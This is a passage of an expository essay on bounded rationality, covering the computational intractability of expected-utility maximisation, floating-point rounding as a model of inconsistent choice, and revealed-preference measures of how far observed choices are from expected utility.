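The exponent grows more slowly than n, so this is subexponential. The algorithms also need no advice, so they refute Camara's nonuniform version along with the original. Theorem 2 in the 2021 version of Camara's paper relies on the refuted conjecture. Camara's website lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

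Theorem 2 is still valid as a conditional statement, but its assumption is false, so it no longer gives a reason to believe the conclusion. Suppose that a utility function has Hadwiger number d. Camara shows that anyone who could maximise it in polynomial time could also solve MAX 2-SAT puzzles with d variables. If d grows faster than log n, then a time that is polynomial in n is subexponential in d, which would lead to a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. The proof assumed that no such algorithm exists, but one is now known.

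The conclusion of Theorem 2 might still be true. A conjecture about the Cluster Editing problem was in a similar position, because researchers had refuted it by assuming the exponential time hypothesis. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) notes that the refutation of the hypothesis reopened the conjecture but did not settle it, and then proves the conjecture by a new argument.

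Much of Theorem 2 holds under a weaker assumption. Camara proves that maximising expected utility is intractable if the Hadwiger number grows at least as fast as some power of n, such as √n, assuming only that NP is not contained in P/poly. This assumption means that polynomial-time programs can't solve every NP problem, even with polynomial-length advice. That leaves uncertain the cases where the Hadwiger number grows faster than log n but more slowly than any power of n, such as (log n)².

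Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with an older one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1 − ε)) for any fixed ε above 0, and the new algorithms are not that fast. A version of this hypothesis that allowed for advice would probably restore most of Theorem 2. If d grows like (log n)², polynomial time in n is 2^(c√d) for some constant c, which is fast enough to violate the hypothesis. The same reasoning works if d grows like log n raised to any power above 1, so the limit on the Hadwiger number would be only slightly looser than Camara's.

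The refutation does not yet affect any real decision-maker. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this kind offer no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Theorem 1 is unaffected even in principle, because it assumes only that P ≠ NP. The new algorithms are far from polynomial-time, so they do not contradict that assumption.

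### The choice trilemma

So far the utility function has been whatever fits a person's choices. But suppose someone has a definite objective, such as profit or pleasure, and no tractable procedure can maximise its expected value. They could choose consistently by maximising the expected value of a simpler utility function, or approximate their objective and accept some inconsistency. Theorem 4 compares the two strategies.

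If NP is not contained in P/poly, then for many objectives, the share of the best possible payoff that a tractable choice rule consistent with the axioms can guarantee falls to zero as the number of decisions grows. A tractable rule that breaks the axioms can guarantee at least half. Camara calls this a trilemma because a decision-maker can have any two of tractability, consistency with the axioms and a guaranteed fixed share of the best payoff, but not all three.

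One such objective is the square root of the total, √(x₁ + … + xₙ). To see how consistency can be costly, imagine 100 decisions and a wheel with 102 equal sectors. Each decision offers two tickets that pay 1 unit:

- A "spread" ticket pays on one sector, which is different for each decision.
- A "bunched" ticket pays on the last two sectors, which are the same for every decision.

Someone with an additively separable utility function that increases with each payment always takes the bunched ticket, since it is twice as likely to pay as the spread ticket. They receive 100 units with probability 2/102 and otherwise nothing, which is worth 10 × 2/102, or about 0.20, under the true objective. Always taking the spread ticket gives 1 unit with probability 100/102, which is worth about 0.98. With 10,000 decisions, the bunched tickets are worth only 0.02 and the spread tickets almost 1.

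A consistent decision-maker could avoid this trap with a different utility function. But Camara shows that if their choices are tractable, that function must treat some large group of decisions as separate, and an adversary can build the trap from that group. The printed proof uses Theorem 2 for this step. The result that assumes only that NP is not contained in P/poly appears to be enough, although the guaranteed share may then fall to zero more slowly. Theorem 4 is therefore still supported as stated.

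The rule that guarantees half is a simple "greedy" one. It goes through the decisions in order and picks whichever option is best given the choices already made, as if later decisions would yield nothing. In the example, it takes one bunched ticket and then 99 spread ones, for a total of 0.99, which is the best possible.

The guarantee holds when having more of any good never hurts and extra units add less value the more one already has. Each greedy step then adds at least as much value as it could remove from the best remaining plan. The total loss is therefore no larger than the value the greedy rule achieves, so the best plan is worth at most twice the greedy one.

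The greedy rule violates continuity because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, which no ordinary utility function can represent. Other good approximations violate the axioms in different ways. A person could find both the greedy choice and the choice that maximises a simple utility function, then take whichever scores better on the true objective. They would never do worse than by maximising the simple function alone, but the utility function that their choices seem to follow would change from menu to menu. For the fruit objective, a randomised procedure guarantees about 63% of the best payoff.

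Camara concludes that a decision-maker can be better off making choices that look irrational to an outside observer. This holds for guarantees, which depend on the least favourable menu. The result does not settle how much a simple, consistent rule would lose on ordinary menus, where the lotteries may be less awkwardly correlated.

### Finite records and unlimited time

Camara's results seem to conflict with earlier work by Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman. In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2011), they studied consumers who buy goods within a budget. They proved that if some utility function fits a finite record of purchases, then a tractable one fits it too. Limits on computing time therefore don't rule out any record that is consistent with maximizing utility.

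The two models are consistent because they assume different information. A finite record of choices is compatible with many utility functions, at least one of which is tractable, so an economist with only a list of someone's purchases could never show that the person's utility function was intractable. Camara considers what a person would choose from every menu, including every pair of lotteries, and these choices determine the utility function except for its unit and zero point.

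Peter Bossaerts, Nitin Yadav and Carsten Murawski were more negative in *Uncertainty and Computational Complexity* (2019), arguing that maximising expected utility is intractable in most situations and that this makes Leonard Savage's axioms implausible. Savage's theory resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's, except that the probabilities come from the person's own beliefs. Camara's theorems make this kind of argument more precise by showing that the difficulty depends on the utility function. If the function is additively separable, making many decisions together is no harder than making them one at a time.

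If we drop the time limit and ask only that a program eventually gives an answer, the axioms become much easier to satisfy, because the program can check all kⁿ combinations. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also has a computable version. If a program answers every question of the form "A or B?" and its answers satisfy the axioms, a second program can calculate the utility of any outcome as accurately as we like, using the halving method from the holiday example. Camara proves a version with time limits, in which tractable choices consistent with expected utility always reveal a utility function that a program can approximate efficiently.

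A program can have a computable utility function and still be unable to decide every comparison between lotteries. Suppose it can calculate utilities to any accuracy but never exactly. If one lottery has a higher expected utility than another, the program will eventually detect the difference by calculating enough decimal places. If the two are exactly equal, it will keep calculating forever, because a difference might still appear at the next decimal place. Completeness requires the program to recognise such ties.

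### Choosing a procedure instead of an option

These results suggest that it may be a mistake to require a bounded decision-maker to make the best choice every time. The statistician I. J. Good proposed type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility after accounting for the time and effort spent thinking. By this standard, a person who is offered a small prize for naming a remote digit of π should guess rather than calculate it.

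Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass built this idea into game theory in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2015). Their players choose programs instead of actions, and a player's utility can depend on how long the program runs as well as on the result. In one example, a player can earn money by correctly stating whether a number is prime, or take a smaller amount for declining to answer. If computing time lowers the player's utility and the number is long enough, declining is the best choice, even though a program could in principle find the right answer.

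Camara points out that "maximise expected utility subject to a time limit" has no clear meaning on its own. One can always improve a program on a particular menu by storing the right answer, but this makes the program slower on other menus. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often each menu comes up.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian addressed this by evaluating whole programs. They fixed a machine and a set of situations with a probability for each. The value of a program p is then

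V(p) = Pr(s₁)·U(p, s₁) + Pr(s₂)·U(p, s₂) + …,

where U(p, s) is the utility of what happens when the machine runs p in situation s, including the effects of any delay. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run has a higher value. For example, take the procedure that finds the best option within a minute on 99% of menus and otherwise settles for something adequate. If the best option is worth 1 and the adequate one 0.6, its value is 0.996. A perfect procedure that sometimes takes a year will score lower if long delays are at all costly.

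The ranking of programs by V satisfies the axioms, because V is itself an expected utility. But the best program's choices need not satisfy them. If comparing scores precisely takes too long, the best program might treat options with similar scores as tied, and so violate transitivity.

A decision-maker with limited time might also choose at random. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser never gains by tossing a coin, but Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's (1997) "absent-minded driver" does. The driver has to leave a motorway at the second of two identical exits, and can't remember whether they have already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. A driver who always leaves gets 0 and one who never leaves gets 1. One who drives on at each exit with probability 2/3 gets 4 × 2/3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 1.33,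 on average. In *Why Be Random?* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Icard proved more generally that a source of randomness can help an agent with finite memory. He has also argued that psychologists should judge the rationality of human thinking against the best that a limited mind could do.

A long-standing objection to this approach is that it leads to an infinite regress. Choosing the best procedure is itself a decision that takes time, and it is usually harder than the original one. The person therefore needs a good procedure for choosing procedures, another for choosing that one, and so on. If they stop at any level without optimising, it is unclear why they could not have skipped optimising at the start.

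Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by separating the decision-maker from whoever evaluates it. A program can be bounded-optimal even if it never considers alternatives to itself, just as an as-if maximiser doesn't need to calculate utilities. A designer may have compared the alternatives beforehand, or evolution may have favoured good procedures. But the designer also has limited time, and evolution doesn't guarantee an optimal procedure.

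A less exact standard is easier to meet. Russell and Subramanian call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on sufficiently hard problems, it would match the best program when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. A program can meet this standard even when nobody knows the deadline. Suppose we have a good program for each possible time limit. We run the programs for one second, two seconds, four seconds, and so on, doubling the limit each time. If someone interrupts at time T, the last program to finish had a time limit of more than a quarter of T. On a machine four times as fast, this sequence would therefore do at least as well as the program designed for a deadline of exactly T, as long as longer time limits never make the answers worse.

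These replies make bounded optimality a coherent way to judge a procedure from outside, once someone has specified the machine and the situations it will face. They are less useful to a person in the middle of a decision, who, much like Simon's satisficer, has to stop deliberating without having worked out whether that is the best point to stop.

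## How far does the comparison with computer arithmetic go?

Limited precision, like limited time, can make a decision-maker break the axioms. An explicit maximiser has to multiply and add to compare its options, and a machine that does this quickly rounds its results. Programmers know that rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms, and they don't conclude that computers can't add. One could treat people's violations of the axioms the same way, as small errors in a calculation that is basically right.

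### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which is scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result, 1.004, to 1.00. Adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Addition on this computer is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c).

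Real computers mostly use double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Binary digits can't express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal digits can't express 1/3, so the computer stores the nearest number available. Walking Randomly's *Floating point addition is not associative* (2014) gives the results of adding three such numbers in two programming languages:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.60000000000000009

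0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.59999999999999998

In the upper sum, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, and the excess carries through to the total. In the lower sum, 0.2 + 0.3 rounds to exactly 0.5, and adding 0.1 gives the closest number to 0.6 that the computer can store. The computer can't store any number between the two totals.

The gap can be much larger. Goldberg (1991), in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, adds 10³⁰, −10³⁰ and 1. If the computer adds the two huge numbers first, they cancel and the total is 1. If it adds −10³⁰ and 1 first, the 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. Some laws of arithmetic still hold despite rounding. For example, x + y always equals y + x on machines that follow the usual standard.

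Expected-utility calculations have the same problem. Suppose a lottery offers three prizes with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each prize has a utility of 1, and winning nothing has a utility of 0. A program that adds the terms in the order listed gives this lottery a higher score for the order 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 than for 0.3, 0.2, 0.1. It therefore ranks one description of the lottery strictly above another, which is a tiny framing effect.

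### Forward and backward error

Numerical analysts measure errors like these in two ways. The forward error is how far the computed answer is from the true answer. The backward error is the smallest change to the inputs that would make the computed answer exactly right.

For example, suppose a calculator gives 1.4 as the square root of 2. The true root is about 1.414, so the forward error is about 0.014, or 1%. But 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96, so the backward error is 0.04, or 2% of the input. If the 2 was a measurement that could easily be off by 0.05, the true input might be 1.96, so 1.4 is as good an answer as anyone could expect. In *What Is Backward Error?*, Higham (2020) says more generally that a backward error no larger than the uncertainty in the data is good enough.

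The mathematician James Wilkinson developed this kind of analysis in the 1950s and 1960s. During the Second World War he had solved a system of twelve equations on a desk calculator, working to ten digits. Hammarling and Higham recount that he lost several leading digits and expected at most six correct figures. He was surprised by how closely his answers fitted the original equations when he substituted them back in. An answer can be some distance from the true solution and still solve a very similar problem exactly.

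Backward error suits decision-making because the inputs are utilities, and people don't know their own utilities to 16 digits. If a rounded score is exactly right for a utility function very close to the decision-maker's own, the rounding hardly matters for that score.

### A rounded score is exact for altered utilities

An expected utility is a sum of products, p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ, where uᵢ is short for u(xᵢ). Each time a computer rounds a result, it multiplies it by 1 + δ, where δ is positive or negative and no larger in size than some small number r. In double precision, r is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. UT Austin's *Backward error analysis of dot product* follows these factors through the calculation. For three outcomes, the computed score is

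[(p₁u₁(1 + a₁) + p₂u₂(1 + a₂))(1 + b₁) + p₃u₃(1 + a₃)](1 + b₂),

where the a's come from rounding the products and the b's from rounding the sums. After we multiply out the brackets, the term for outcome 1 is p₁u₁(1 + a₁)(1 + b₁)(1 + b₂). We can attach all three factors to the utility and call the result u₁′. If we do the same for the other outcomes, the computed score is exactly p₁u₁′ + p₂u₂′ + p₃u₃′. It is the true expected utility of the same lottery for someone with slightly different utilities.

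The classical bound on these alterations, as a fraction of each utility, is nr/(1 − nr). Jeannerod and Rump (2013), in *Improved error bounds for inner products in floating-point arithmetic*, reduced it to nr, for any number of outcomes and any order of addition, as long as no intermediate result is too large or too small for the format. With ten outcomes in double precision, no utility has to change by more than about one part in 10¹⁵. The matching bound on the forward error is

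|computed score − true score| ≤ nr(|p₁u₁| + … + |pₙuₙ|).

We could attach the factors to the probabilities instead, but the altered probabilities might not add up to 1.

### Why no single altered function need fit

This is good news for the rounding decision-maker, but it applies to one lottery at a time, because the alterations depend on how the computer rounds, which depends on the lottery. UT Austin's *Matrix-vector multiplication* covers the general problem of multiplying each row of a table by the same list of numbers. Every computed result is exact for a slightly altered list, but each row may need a different altered list. For a decision-maker, each row contains the probabilities in one lottery, and the list is the utility function.

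Lecture slides from the University of Pisa show the same problem in a table that multiplies each of 1, 2 and 3 by each of 4, 5 and 6, with exaggerated errors. The top row begins 4.01, 4.99 and the next begins 7.99, 10.01. Every entry is nearly right, but the rows are no longer multiples of one another, so no change to the six inputs would produce the whole table.

To see how this affects the axioms, suppose a program calculates expected utilities exactly but then rounds each score to one decimal place. As in the holiday example, a week at the seaside has utility 1 and staying home has utility 0.

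| Chance of the seaside | Exact score | Rounded score | Seaside utility that makes the rounded score exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 34% | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 36% | 0.36 | 0.4 | 1.11 |
| 38% | 0.38 | 0.4 | 1.05 |

The program gives the 34% and 30% lotteries the same score. Mixing each half-and-half with the 38% lottery produces a 36% chance and a 34% chance. These score 0.4 and 0.3, so the program ranks the first mixture above the second, which violates Independence.

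Each rounded score in the table is the exact expected utility for some seaside utility fairly close to 1. But no single pair of utilities for the seaside and home, however far from the originals, can reproduce all the program's rankings. The program ranks a 34% chance of the seaside equal to a 30% chance, which is possible only if the seaside is no better than home. In that case a 36% chance couldn't beat a 34% chance, but the program ranks it higher.

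The other axioms still hold. The program's preferences are complete and transitive because every lottery has one fixed score, and numbers are ordered. Transitivity would fail if the program treated any two options with similar scores as tied, instead of rounding each score separately. Continuity holds because, as the proportions of a mixture change from all of one lottery to all of the other, its exact score passes through every value in between.

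If the score isn't fixed, transitivity can fail too. Suppose a program adds the left-hand option's terms from top to bottom and the right-hand option's from bottom to top. Lotteries A, B and C all have chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, in that order, of prizes with a utility of 1. Whichever lottery is on the left scores very slightly higher, so presenting A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A produces a cycle.

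Rounding to one decimal place changes a score by at most 0.05, so, measured by its own unrounded scores, each program's choice is worth at most 0.1 less than the best option.

### Nearly equal options

To choose between two lotteries, a decision-maker needs only the sign of EU(A) − EU(B), not its size. When the two expected utilities are close, even the sign is hard to get right. For example, *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) notes that a sum of products can have a small backward error and still have an arbitrarily large relative forward error if its true value is zero.

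Higham's rule of thumb is that the forward error is at most roughly the backward error times a "condition number", which measures how sensitive the answer is to its inputs. For the difference between two positive numbers a and b, the condition number is (a + b)/|a − b|. For scores of 0.36 and 0.34, that is 0.70/0.02 = 35. Rounding to one decimal place changes each score by between 11% and 12%, but it changes the difference from 0.02 to 0.1, an error of 400%. Goldberg calls this catastrophic cancellation. Subtracting removes the leading digits that the numbers share and leaves mainly the digits that rounding has affected.

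Rounding is therefore most likely to reverse a choice when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a reversal matters least. In other computations, an error in a close case can be serious. Shewchuk (1996), in *Robust Adaptive Floating-Point Geometric Predicates*, describes how a program that tests which side of a line a point falls on can crash or run forever if it gets the wrong answer for a point very close to the line. Shewchuk's remedy is to calculate roughly, check whether the possible error could change the sign of the result, and add precision only if it could.

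A decision-maker can do the same. In the holiday example, lottery L was worth 0.62 and lottery M 0.65. Estimates accurate only to within 0.05 are too rough to settle the choice, but estimates accurate to within 0.01 settle it, and any further calculation is wasted.

Since only the sign matters, a better estimate of one option can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose someone underestimates both lotteries by 0.05, so they score L at 0.57 and M at 0.60. They correctly choose M. If they then study L further and correct its score to 0.62, they switch to L. A salesperson can exploit this by giving a customer more information about one product than about its rivals, even if all the information is true.

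### When rounding changes a language model's answer

Rounding errors can change what a language model writes. At each step, the model calculates a score for every token, which is a word or part of a word, that could come next. At a setting called temperature 0, the software picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by giving the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

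Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences between repeated runs to the server's workload. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the software divides up long sums. Dividing a sum differently changes the order of addition, and so the rounding. People often attribute the differences to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which would also change the order of addition, but repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same hardware gave identical results.

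When the company used routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. The routines were slower, though. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a program for running language models.

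The scores here measure how likely a token is, not how desirable it is, so the varying answers don't violate the axioms. But a tiny error decides a close comparison between tokens, as it does between nearly equal lotteries. Each token affects the ones after it, so the texts can then drift further apart. The variation looks random to a user, although the same set of requests always gives the same result. A person's inconsistent answers might similarly depend on something the experimenter doesn't record.

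### Where people differ from computers

Rounding is a poor model of some failures of bounded decision-makers. In Camara's fruit example, choice bracketing can halve a person's expected utility without any error in the arithmetic. Truncation error, which comes from cutting a calculation short, is a closer comparison, and Higham notes that backward error can describe it too. But the change to the problem needn't be small. Choosing each fruit separately is exactly right for someone who values two pieces of fruit twice as much as one, whereas the person in the example gets nothing from a second piece.

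Computer arithmetic is also predictable by design. The IEEE standard, which most manufacturers follow, specifies the result of each basic operation, so programmers can prove in advance how large an error could be. If the possible error is too large, they can use more digits or a better method. Goldberg describes one such method, Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error in each addition and corrects for it later. In a simple sum of n numbers, the backward error of a term can grow in proportion to n, but with Kahan's method it stays at about the size of two rounding errors.

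Nobody has such a specification for people. Experiments can estimate how often people choose inconsistently, but not how bad their next choice could be. More thought may help, but a change of mind is harder to interpret than a change in a computer's answer after extra precision, which normally brings the answer closer to the truth. The person may have corrected a mistake or may simply want something different.

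Another difference is the direction of the errors. Rounding to the nearest number can push a result up or down, so the errors in a long sum often partly cancel. Higham and Mary point out in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels* that worst-case bounds can greatly overestimate the error for this reason. If rounding errors are independent and average out to zero, the bound grows roughly with √n instead of n, so a million roundings add up to about as much error as a thousand that all go the same way.

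People often depart from the axioms in a consistent direction. In the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, the usual common-ratio pattern prevailed far more often than its opposite. Averaging over many choices reduces random errors but not a bias like this.

Rounding in computer arithmetic can also be biased. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but a computer's total eventually stops growing because each new term is too small to change it. According to *A framework for trackable and modular rounding error analysis* (2026), this happens after about two million terms in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits. Every later term is lost, which makes the total too low. Similarly, someone who treats each one-in-a-million risk as zero ignores a total risk of about 1% after taking 10,000 of them.

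The comparison is weakest where it needs a correct answer to judge errors against. The sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 is 0.6 whatever a computer prints, and an explicit maximiser's stored utilities provide a similar standard for its choices. A person may have no stored utilities, in which case the main evidence about what they want is their choices, including the ones that might be mistakes.

Backward error is easier to apply to people because it doesn't require a correct answer. In the common-ratio problem, the majority choices imply that u(3,000) is above 0.8 in the first choice and below 0.8 in the second, on a scale where u(0) = 0 and u(4,000) = 1. A change from 0.801 to 0.799 would explain this, so the choices alone don't show how large the inconsistency is.

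Points of indifference give more information. Under prospect theory with the median parameters from 1992, a person is indifferent between 3,000 for certain and a 94% chance of 4,000, which makes u(3,000) equal to 0.94. They are also indifferent between a 25% chance of 3,000 and roughly a 15% chance of 4,000, which makes u(3,000) about 0.6. The gap between these values is far too large to compare with floating-point rounding. It may not be typical, though, since McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio preference when they asked people for valuations instead of choices. Even a precise measurement of the gap wouldn't show which choice was mistaken. If u(3,000) is 0.94, the riskier option is wrong in the second choice, but if it is 0.6, the safer option is wrong in the first.

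## How small a correction would make observed choices consistent?

Economists who study shopping and investment use a version of backward error. They take a record of someone's choices and ask how much they would have to change it before a utility function could explain it. The answer depends on whether they change the person's budget, the prices, the probabilities or the list of choices itself.

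### Afriat's efficiency index

The most widely used measure comes from the economist Sydney Afriat, who proposed it in the early 1970s. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives a small example, which we can restate as a person who spends £10 a week on fruit:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
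| 1 | £0.50 | £1.00 | 4 apples, 8 pears | £5 |
| 2 | £1.00 | £0.50 | 10 apples | £8 |

In week 1, the shopper could have bought ten apples for half the money but chose the mixed basket. In week 2, they could have bought the mixed basket for £8 but chose ten apples. If more fruit is always better, no utility function fits both choices.

Afriat proposed counting a choice as evidence of a preference only when the rejected basket was cheap enough. If we count every rejected basket that cost up to 90% of the money spent, both choices count and contradict each other. Below 80%, the week 2 choice stops counting and the contradiction disappears. The index is the threshold at which the last contradiction disappears, which is 0.8 here. Consistent choices score 1.

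Researchers often say that a person with an index of 0.8 wastes 20% of their income. Echenique objects that waste implies a goal the shopper could have reached more cheaply, and it is unclear what that goal is because no utility function fits these choices. If the goal were to get the same two baskets, the shopper could have bought each one at the other week's prices, for £13 instead of £20, which saves 35%.

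A more careful reading is that, under some utility function, the shopper could not have done better in either week with less than 80% of what they spent that week, and that no utility function makes this true of both weeks for a higher percentage. Echenique recommends this wording, and *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends it as a clear meaning for the index.

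In 2020, Paweł Dziewulski interpreted the index as a measure of a just-noticeable difference, the point at which a person begins to tell similar baskets apart. In week 2, £10 would have bought five apples and ten pears, a quarter more of each fruit than the mixed basket contained. Someone who can't reliably notice a difference of that size might choose ten apples even if they slightly prefer the mixed basket. Such a person resembles the program that treated holidays with similar scores as tied.

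### Discarding choices and pumping money

Afriat's index depends on the worst contradiction, so it may not reflect how often a person is inconsistent. Echenique gives the example of Alice, who follows one utility function in nine periods out of ten and a very different one in the tenth, and Bob, who alternates between the same two functions. At the prices in the example, both have an index of 0.8.

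In 1985 Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed counting the fewest choices one has to discard to make the rest consistent. The count is one for Alice and five for Bob. This measure has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how serious each contradiction is. The fruit shopper's count would be one whether the mixed basket cost £8 or £9.99 in week 2.

Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum's money pump index (2011) measures how much the contradictions could cost the shopper. A money pump is a sequence of trades that a person would accept one by one but that together are certain to leave them worse off. A trader who could buy each fruit basket at the other week's prices would pay £13 in total and sell the baskets to the shopper for £20. The £7 profit is 35% of the shopper's spending, so the index is 0.35. In longer records, the index combines the losses from many cycles.

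### Some utility function or expected utility?

In their original form, all three measures test only whether some utility function fits the choices. Expected utility is a much stricter requirement. Suppose an experimenter gives a person 100 tokens to buy points in two accounts, then flips a fair coin to decide which account to pay out. A point costs one token in account 1 and two tokens in account 2. The person buys 20 points in account 1 and 40 in account 2.

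Suppose a person buys 20 points in account 1 and 40 in account 2, and each account is equally likely to be the one that pays out. The same budget would have bought 40 points in account 1 and 30 in account 2. An even chance of 40 or 30 is better than an even chance of 20 or 40 for anyone who prefers more points, so the person's choice is dominated and violates expected utility. But Afriat's index is still 1, the value for fully consistent choices, because there is no second choice for this one to conflict with. A utility function that favours account 2 could explain it.

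### Perturbing beliefs, prices or utilities

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, measure the distance from expected utility directly. They assume that people are risk-averse, so that an extra point never adds more utility than the one before. An expected-utility maximiser who buys points in both accounts then satisfies

μ₁u′(x₁) / μ₂u′(x₂) = p₁ / p₂,

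where μ is an account's probability, p is the price of a point and u′(x) is the utility that one more point adds when the account already holds x.

In the example, the price ratio on the right is 1/2. The probabilities are equal, and an extra point adds at least as much utility at 20 points as at 40, so the left side is at least 1. There are three ways to repair the equation:

- The person believes that account 2 is twice as likely to pay out as account 1.
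- The person misreads the two prices as equal.
- For this choice, the person values points in account 2 twice as much as points in account 1.

Any of these corrections makes the choice optimal if utility rises linearly between 20 and 40 points. Each changes one ratio by a factor of 2, and no smaller change would work. Echenique and colleagues write this factor as 1 + e, so here e = 1.

For a longer record, they look for a single utility function that fits every choice but let the person's beliefs vary from choice to choice. For each choice k and each pair of accounts s and t, the believed odds must stay close to the true odds:

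1/(1 + e) ≤ (μₛᵏ/μₜᵏ) / (μₛ/μₜ) ≤ 1 + e.

The smallest e that makes this possible is the person's score, e\*. A score of 0 means the choices fit risk-averse expected utility exactly. A large enough e can fit any choices.

The score is the same whether we change beliefs, prices or utilities. An optimal choice satisfies μₛu′(xₛ) = λpₛ, where λ is the same for every account in that choice. Multiplying the belief μₛ by c has the same effect on this equation as multiplying the utility of points in account s by c, or dividing the price pₛ by c. The altered beliefs might not add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total fixes this and changes only λ. The limits on e are the same for a factor and its inverse, so any repair of one kind can be converted into a repair of another with the same e.

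If nobody knows the true probabilities, the method instead compares a person's beliefs across choices. The person in the example would then be perfectly consistent, since they might always have thought account 2 twice as likely.

To test a given e, Echenique and colleagues use a precise version of the rule that people buy less of what costs more. They pair purchases so that the first in each pair is larger than the second, and each choice appears first as often as it appears second. They divide the first probability-adjusted price in each pair by the second and multiply the ratios. For an exact expected-utility maximiser, the product can't exceed 1, because the λs cancel and u′ never rises as purchases grow. With perturbations, the product can reach (1 + e)ᵐ, where m is the number of pairs left after cancelling any purchase that appears in both places. They prove that a record fits expected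 utility to within e exactly when it passes every such test.

The method therefore starts from the expected-utility formula and a finite set of choices, whereas the theorems in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2026) start from relaxed axioms.

### How far are people from expected utility?

Echenique and colleagues applied the method to three large online surveys, one run by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues in the Netherlands and two by Leandro Carvalho and colleagues in the United States. Each participant made 25 choices between two equally likely accounts at varying prices.

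| Survey | People | Mean e\* | Median e\* | Correlation of e\* with Afriat's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands, 2014 | 1,182 | 3.03 | 2.73 | −0.18 |
| United States, 2016 | 1,119 | 2.48 | 2.53 | −0.12 |
| United States, 2019 | 1,423 | 2.49 | 2.08 | −0.35 |

Only five of the 3,724 people made choices that fit risk-averse expected utility exactly. A score of 2.73 is large, because it means that in at least one choice the person acted as if a 50% chance were about 79%.

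The correlations are negative because a high Afriat index means consistency and a high e\* means inconsistency, but they are weak. Among people with a perfect Afriat index, e\* varied as much as in the whole sample. Dominated choices help explain this, because Afriat's index can miss them entirely, whereas a person who buys more points in an account that costs four times as much gets an e\* of at least 3. People made six to nine dominated choices on average.

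The score depends on a person's worst choice, so one slip could in principle distort it. When Echenique and colleagues dropped each person's one or two worst choices, the general pattern of correlations stayed the same. Younger people, employed people and those who did better on cognitive tests were closer to expected utility on average.

### Two related measures

De Clippel and Rozen (2023), in *Relaxed Optimization*, independently developed almost the same measure. Their index, ε, also limits the mismatch between prices and the value a person puts on extra units, but it runs from 0 to 1. For risk-averse expected utility, e\* = ε/(1 − ε), so an e\* of 1 corresponds to an ε of 0.5. They can also use the index with other families of utility functions, which lets them separate the sources of a person's inconsistency.

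In the Dutch data, most of the extra distance between fitting some utility function and fitting expected utility came from a mild requirement that people treat two equally likely accounts as interchangeable. For about 65% of people, also requiring expected utility added almost nothing to the distance. This is weak evidence for expected utility, because de Clippel and Rozen found a similar pattern in simulated random choices. With two accounts that are always equally likely, the experiment can barely distinguish expected utility from other ways of valuing lotteries. Varying the probabilities would make a better test.

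*Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2020) adapts Afriat's index to expected utility. The method does not require risk aversion, so a risk-seeking person whose choices are consistent with expected utility can get a perfect score. In the 2016 survey, the median was 0.89 on Afriat's original index and 0.73 on the expected-utility version.

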